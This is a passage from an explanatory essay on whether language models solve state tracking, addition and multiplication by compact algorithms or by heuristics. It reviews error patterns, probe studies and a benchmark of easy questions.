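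*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes the overall result look less favourable to transformers. It trained networks with 275 million weights on sequences of 8 to 256 variable updates, some of which swapped the values of two variables. The transformers didn't fully learn this task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a stored state after each token, fully learned it at those lengths.

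A difference in training may explain why this experiment failed where the earlier ones succeeded. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly gave their networks the correct state after every step, while the newer experiment trained its networks on a sequence followed by its final state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) tested transformers on code that shuffles variables and found that they needed frequent information about the state to learn the task. Liu and colleagues had seen the same problem when they hid more of the intermediate states. The newer experiment's longer sequences may also have contributed to the failure. Ordinary text rarely states the value of every variable after every change, so a transformer may seldom learn a shortcut that it is able to represent.

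### When compact procedures appear

These tasks differ in whether a short parallel procedure fits into the network. The general shortcut for following a shuffle needs vectors with roughly as many entries as there are states. Five objects have 120 possible orders, which is manageable. An Othello board has 3<sup>64</sup> ways to fill its squares, about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Most can't occur in a game, but far too many remain for a network whose vectors have 512 entries. Othello may have a more compact shortcut that nobody has found. Chess has a similar problem, since 30 legal moves per turn give 27,000 possible sequences of three moves.

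How much a network gains from partial rules also matters. An Othello rule that is right in most positions immediately improves many predictions, and a preference for safe moves helps in most chess games. For shuffles of five objects, a network that assigns each shuffle a number and adds the numbers up can learn only the parity of the result. Knowing the parity reduces the loss only from 4.8 to 4.1 for a model that otherwise guesses evenly. Partial rules help even less in modular addition when the modulus is prime. The compact procedures therefore appeared mostly in tasks where approximate rules leave a large part of the loss.

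The choice of examples exaggerates the contrast. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead on puzzles they had chosen because heuristics seemed unlikely to solve them, while the decision trees used for Othello could only capture short rules. The tasks also differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most.

The shuffling experiments are more informative because Li and colleagues changed the training but kept the final task the same. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned to group shuffles without using parity. When the researchers first trained them to predict only parity, the models consistently kept the parity rule after learning the full task. So a network's solution can depend on which partial rules it learned first, even when it can learn a procedure that doesn't need them.

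## What errors on longer and altered problems show

Column addition works for numbers of any length and doesn't depend on how someone phrases the question. A network that runs an algorithm like this should be able to solve longer and reworded problems, while one that relies on heuristics should fail on problems where few of them apply. Researchers can test this without access to the network's internals, which the companies behind the best commercial models don't share.

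Neither failure nor success on these problems is strong evidence of whether a network uses an algorithm or heuristics. A sound procedure can fail on long problems if its steps are slightly unreliable. A network that gets each column right 99% of the time will get about 90% of 10-column sums right, but only 37% of 100-column sums. A network can also fail on a new wording because the wording doesn't trigger the right procedure. Llama-3.1-8B can often work out what month comes six months after August, but it does worse when the same kind of problem is worded as a remainder modulo 12. Heuristics can also succeed on every problem in a test, since as few as 23 simple rules can pick out any number from 0 to 299.

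The problems a network gets wrong, and the answers it gives instead, can help show which method it uses, because different methods should produce different errors.

### Carries near a threshold

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, did this for much longer sums than those in the studies of waves and helices. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, add three 10-digit numbers without writing out any steps. The model reads and writes one digit at a time, starting from the left. This makes carrying difficult, because the model has to compute the carry into each column before it writes any of the columns to the right.

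Take 123 + 392 + 136, which is 651. The hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the units digits to 11. To write the first digit of the answer, the model needs to know how much carries over from the tens and units. Wen and colleagues define a quantity called the carry potential:

*Φ = r<sub>1</sub>/10 + r<sub>2</sub>/100 + r<sub>3</sub>/1000 + …*

Here *r<sub>1</sub>* is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r<sub>2</sub>* is the sum in the column after that, and so on. In the example, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6.

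Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. An estimate of 1.51 has to be off by about half a unit to give the wrong carry, while an estimate of 1.98 only has to be off by 0.02. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

*P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)*

where *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The fitted noise was 0.05 for sums of three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. With these values, the formula gives the following probabilities of a wrong carry:

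| Carry potential | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | Almost 0 | 0.003% | 4.6% |
| 1.90 | 2.3% | 20% | 34% |
| 1.98 | 34% | 43% | 47% |

The model's mistakes on 10,000 sums of three numbers had the predicted pattern. Errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare in between, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. Of the 705 errors in the fifth digit, 657 were off by one. In an example with 12-digit numbers, the right answer was 1,315,288,899,060 and the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The digits in the millions column add up to 18 and the carry potential is 0.90, so nothing carries into that column and its digit should be 8, but the model wrote 9, as if the carry potential were 1.

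The formula describes where errors occur better than how many occur. If all values of δ are equally likely, noise of 0.05 should affect about 4% of digits, so at most 44% of 11-digit answers should contain an error. In a later experiment on the same task, the model got 72% of its answers wrong.

That experiment tested whether the model still had the information it needed when it made a mistake. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column's sum from the final layer, and another to read the carry potential. They kept the model's digit if it matched the column's sum plus a plausible carry, allowing the estimated potential to be off by 0.1. Otherwise, they replaced it with the digit the two probes implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of fully correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%.

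The repair therefore leaves most wrong answers wrong, and a probe trained to predict the right digit directly did almost as well, with 89.1% of digits correct. In a variation with no allowance for error in the carry estimate, the repair got 86.7% of digits right. Giving it the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, and giving it the true carry raised it to 96.0%, so the carry is evidently the weak part of the calculation.

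Wen and colleagues also tried a causal test, in which they pushed the final layer's activations from a cluster of sums with a carry of 1 towards a cluster with a carry of 2. In the examples they show, the output switched from 4 to 5 after a smaller push when the sum was close to the threshold. But the model answers 5 for the sums in the second cluster, so pushing towards it would favour 5 even if the model had no continuous estimate of the carry.

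The results fit a compact procedure with one imprecise step better than a collection of unrelated rules. The same two quantities, a column sum and a carry, describe the calculation in every column, and one noise level predicts which sums the model is likely to get wrong. If the errors came from gaps between unrelated rules, they would more likely depend on the particular digits. The error pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B, although the formula fitted those models less well.

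However, the procedure is only approximate. A carry potential of 0.999999999 has to be accurate to nine decimal places to give the right carry, so a model that estimates it roughly will fail on such sums even if it does well on others. Combining a rough size with an exact digit resembles the two paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which someone could reasonably call heuristics. Rules for ranges would also tend to be least reliable near the edges of those ranges.

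### A network that learned to multiply

Multiplication is harder because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the two numbers' digits *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>*. Digit *k* of the product is then the last digit of

*Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> + carry from the column to the right*

In 8331 × 5015, the thousands column sums to 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48. Adding a carry of 1 gives 49, so the digit is 9 and the new carry is 4.

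In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with all digits written from right to left. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the transformers got less than 1% of whole answers right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The networks learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle.

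The team then trained the same two-layer architecture with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included written steps between the question and the answer, such as 48, 360 and the running total of 408 for 12 × 34. The team removed a few tokens from these steps after each pass through the data until the network had to answer without them. After training on 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of the possible pairs, the network got all 1,000 test problems right, so it can't have stored the answers.

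Bai and colleagues found a regular pattern in this network's attention. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about that pair at the current position. The second layer then collects the pairs needed for the next digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, it collects *a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>0</sub>*, *a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>* and *a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>2</sub>*, along with pairs that affect the carry. A probe could read the column's total, including the carry, much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed.

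The pattern of which digits to combine looks like part of an algorithm because it follows long multiplication. But an attention head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors. A later part of the network has to turn this sum into the digits' product, and Bai and colleagues don't show how. The network might have a separate rule for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. They also trained and tested the network only on four-digit numbers, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that the method would work on longer ones.

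They report that the network represents digits with waves, as the addition networks do. A constant and waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 account for 99% of the variation in a typical final activation pattern. This percentage is high partly because the pattern has only ten values, one per digit. The same waves would account for more than half of the variation in ten random numbers.

The comparison between the two networks is the strongest result because it shows that the architecture could multiply, even though ordinary training failed to teach it to. Adding the column totals, such as 49 in the example, as a training target also raised accuracy to 99% with no written steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and attributes the difficulty to the format of the problems. Its network arranges the products of digits in a two-dimensional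 grid and repeatedly applies a small local step, using only 321 parameters. The way researchers write problems down can therefore affect how a network handles longer ones.

### Multiplication errors with the right parity

If models multiply by adding up partial products, noise in the carries might explain their multiplication errors too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (October 2026) tested this in *Close enough?* on five small open models, which had to answer 16,991 problems immediately, ranging from 1 × 1 digits to 3 × 4 digits. For Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers, the formula from the addition study fitted worse than predicting the average error rate everywhere. One possible reason is that the carries are much larger. The carry potential is always below 3 when adding three numbers, but it reaches 17 for 99 × 99.

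Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit. A random wrong digit would match about 44% of the time. In the two highest columns, the ten thousands and hundred thousands, most errors were instead off by one (64% and 85%).

To get the parity of the tens digit right, a model needs more than the rule that an even number times anything is even. The tens digit of 13 × 17 comes from 1×7 + 3×1 plus a carry of 2 from the units, which makes 12. The model has to combine two products and a carry to determine that this digit is even. Many of the wrong answers therefore seem to come from a partly successful calculation. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more robustly than the exact digit, which would fit a network that uses waves with a period of 2.

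They didn't look inside the models, though, and rules about odd and even numbers could produce the same errors. The pattern also isn't general:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

The smaller Qwen3.5 model was more accurate than the larger one but preserved parity much less often. Models with similar scores can evidently make quite different mistakes, and may use different methods. For Gemma and Llama, low accuracy may hide any pattern.

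### When the model writes out its steps

In all of these experiments, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that can write out steps could add from right to left and record each carry as a whole number, so it would not have to estimate a carry potential of 1.98. It could multiply by writing down each partial product and then adding them.

Each step might still rely on heuristics. The model could get 8 × 5 = 40 from a memorised table or from several overlapping rules, while the sequence of steps follows an exact procedure. People do long multiplication in much the same way, using a times table they learned by heart. A model can therefore follow an algorithm over a page of working without using one to produce each token.

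Even a small error rate per step can make long problems difficult. If a four-digit multiplication takes 40 written steps and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will get about 96% of the problems right. Multiplying 20-digit numbers takes roughly 25 times as many steps, so its accuracy falls to about 37% unless it checks its work. A user who saw only this drop might conclude that the model had never learned the procedure.

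*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reasoning before the answer helps current models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. A model passes a group only if it answers all four variants correctly in each of four runs. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at low instead of high effort, its pass rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 percentage points on visual questions.

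This suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon depends on intermediate steps for many of the symbolic questions. But models vary a lot, and lower effort barely changed the overall pass rate of Gemini 4 Neon, a related model. Written steps also don't guarantee a correct final answer. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different one. Nearly all of the 132 failures came from small, fast models.

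### Research mathematics and easy questions

Current models can also carry out far longer chains of reasoning than any sum requires. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, according to the company's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). The models produced the final proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day.

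A proof that nobody had found before can't have come from a store of memorised answers. If these models use heuristics, such a proof is also strong evidence that heuristics don't have to break down on unfamiliar problems. But Lean checks only the finished proof, which doesn't show how the models found it. They could have used heuristics to propose promising steps and thrown away the ones that failed, as mathematicians often do.

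The same generation of models still makes mistakes on easy questions. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 86% of the groups. Some drop is inevitable, because one failure in 16 tries fails a group. But if each answer independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass only 61% of the groups, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions.

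Most of the groups that the best models failed contained only one question that gave them trouble, which could reflect gaps in each model's rules. But different models often failed on the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested had trouble with the same variant, and the other three variants caused few errors. Something about that variant was probably hard to see or interpret, although models trained on similar data could also share the same gaps.

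Errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects that partly hide one another, accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. These errors are weak evidence about whether a model has a general procedure for counting, since even a perfect procedure gives the wrong total if the model can't make out one of the objects.

The clearest sign of heuristics is that in 8% of the wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, a model would give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after Kelly and colleagues had changed the condition that made it correct, apparently because the familiar wording outweighed the changed detail. These errors were less than 1% of all responses, and the percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the errors.

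People make this kind of mistake too. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. Such errors show that a shortcut can determine the answer, but not that the person or model is unable to work it out. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong.

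### What behaviour can rule out

A model's behaviour can rule out some explanations of how it works. A model whose errors cluster near carry thresholds isn't doing exact column addition, and one whose wrong digits nearly always have the right parity isn't guessing them at random.

We can't distinguish two mechanisms by their behaviour if they give the same answers, including the same mistakes. A lookup table for addition modulo 113 can match the Clock algorithm on every possible pair of numbers. Testing longer problems helps only if the two mechanisms would behave differently on them, and a fixed-size network may be unable to read or represent those problems.

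An explanation is more convincing when researchers identify the mechanism first and use it to predict behaviour than when they infer the mechanism from behaviour. Gao and colleagues first worked out that a small network averages open brackets instead of counting them, and then correctly predicted that it would fail on long nested lists. The failures alone could have been explained in many other ways. For addition in Qwen3-4B, the equivalent test would be to find the parts that estimate the carry, make their estimate more or less noisy, and check whether the errors near the thresholds change as the formula predicts.
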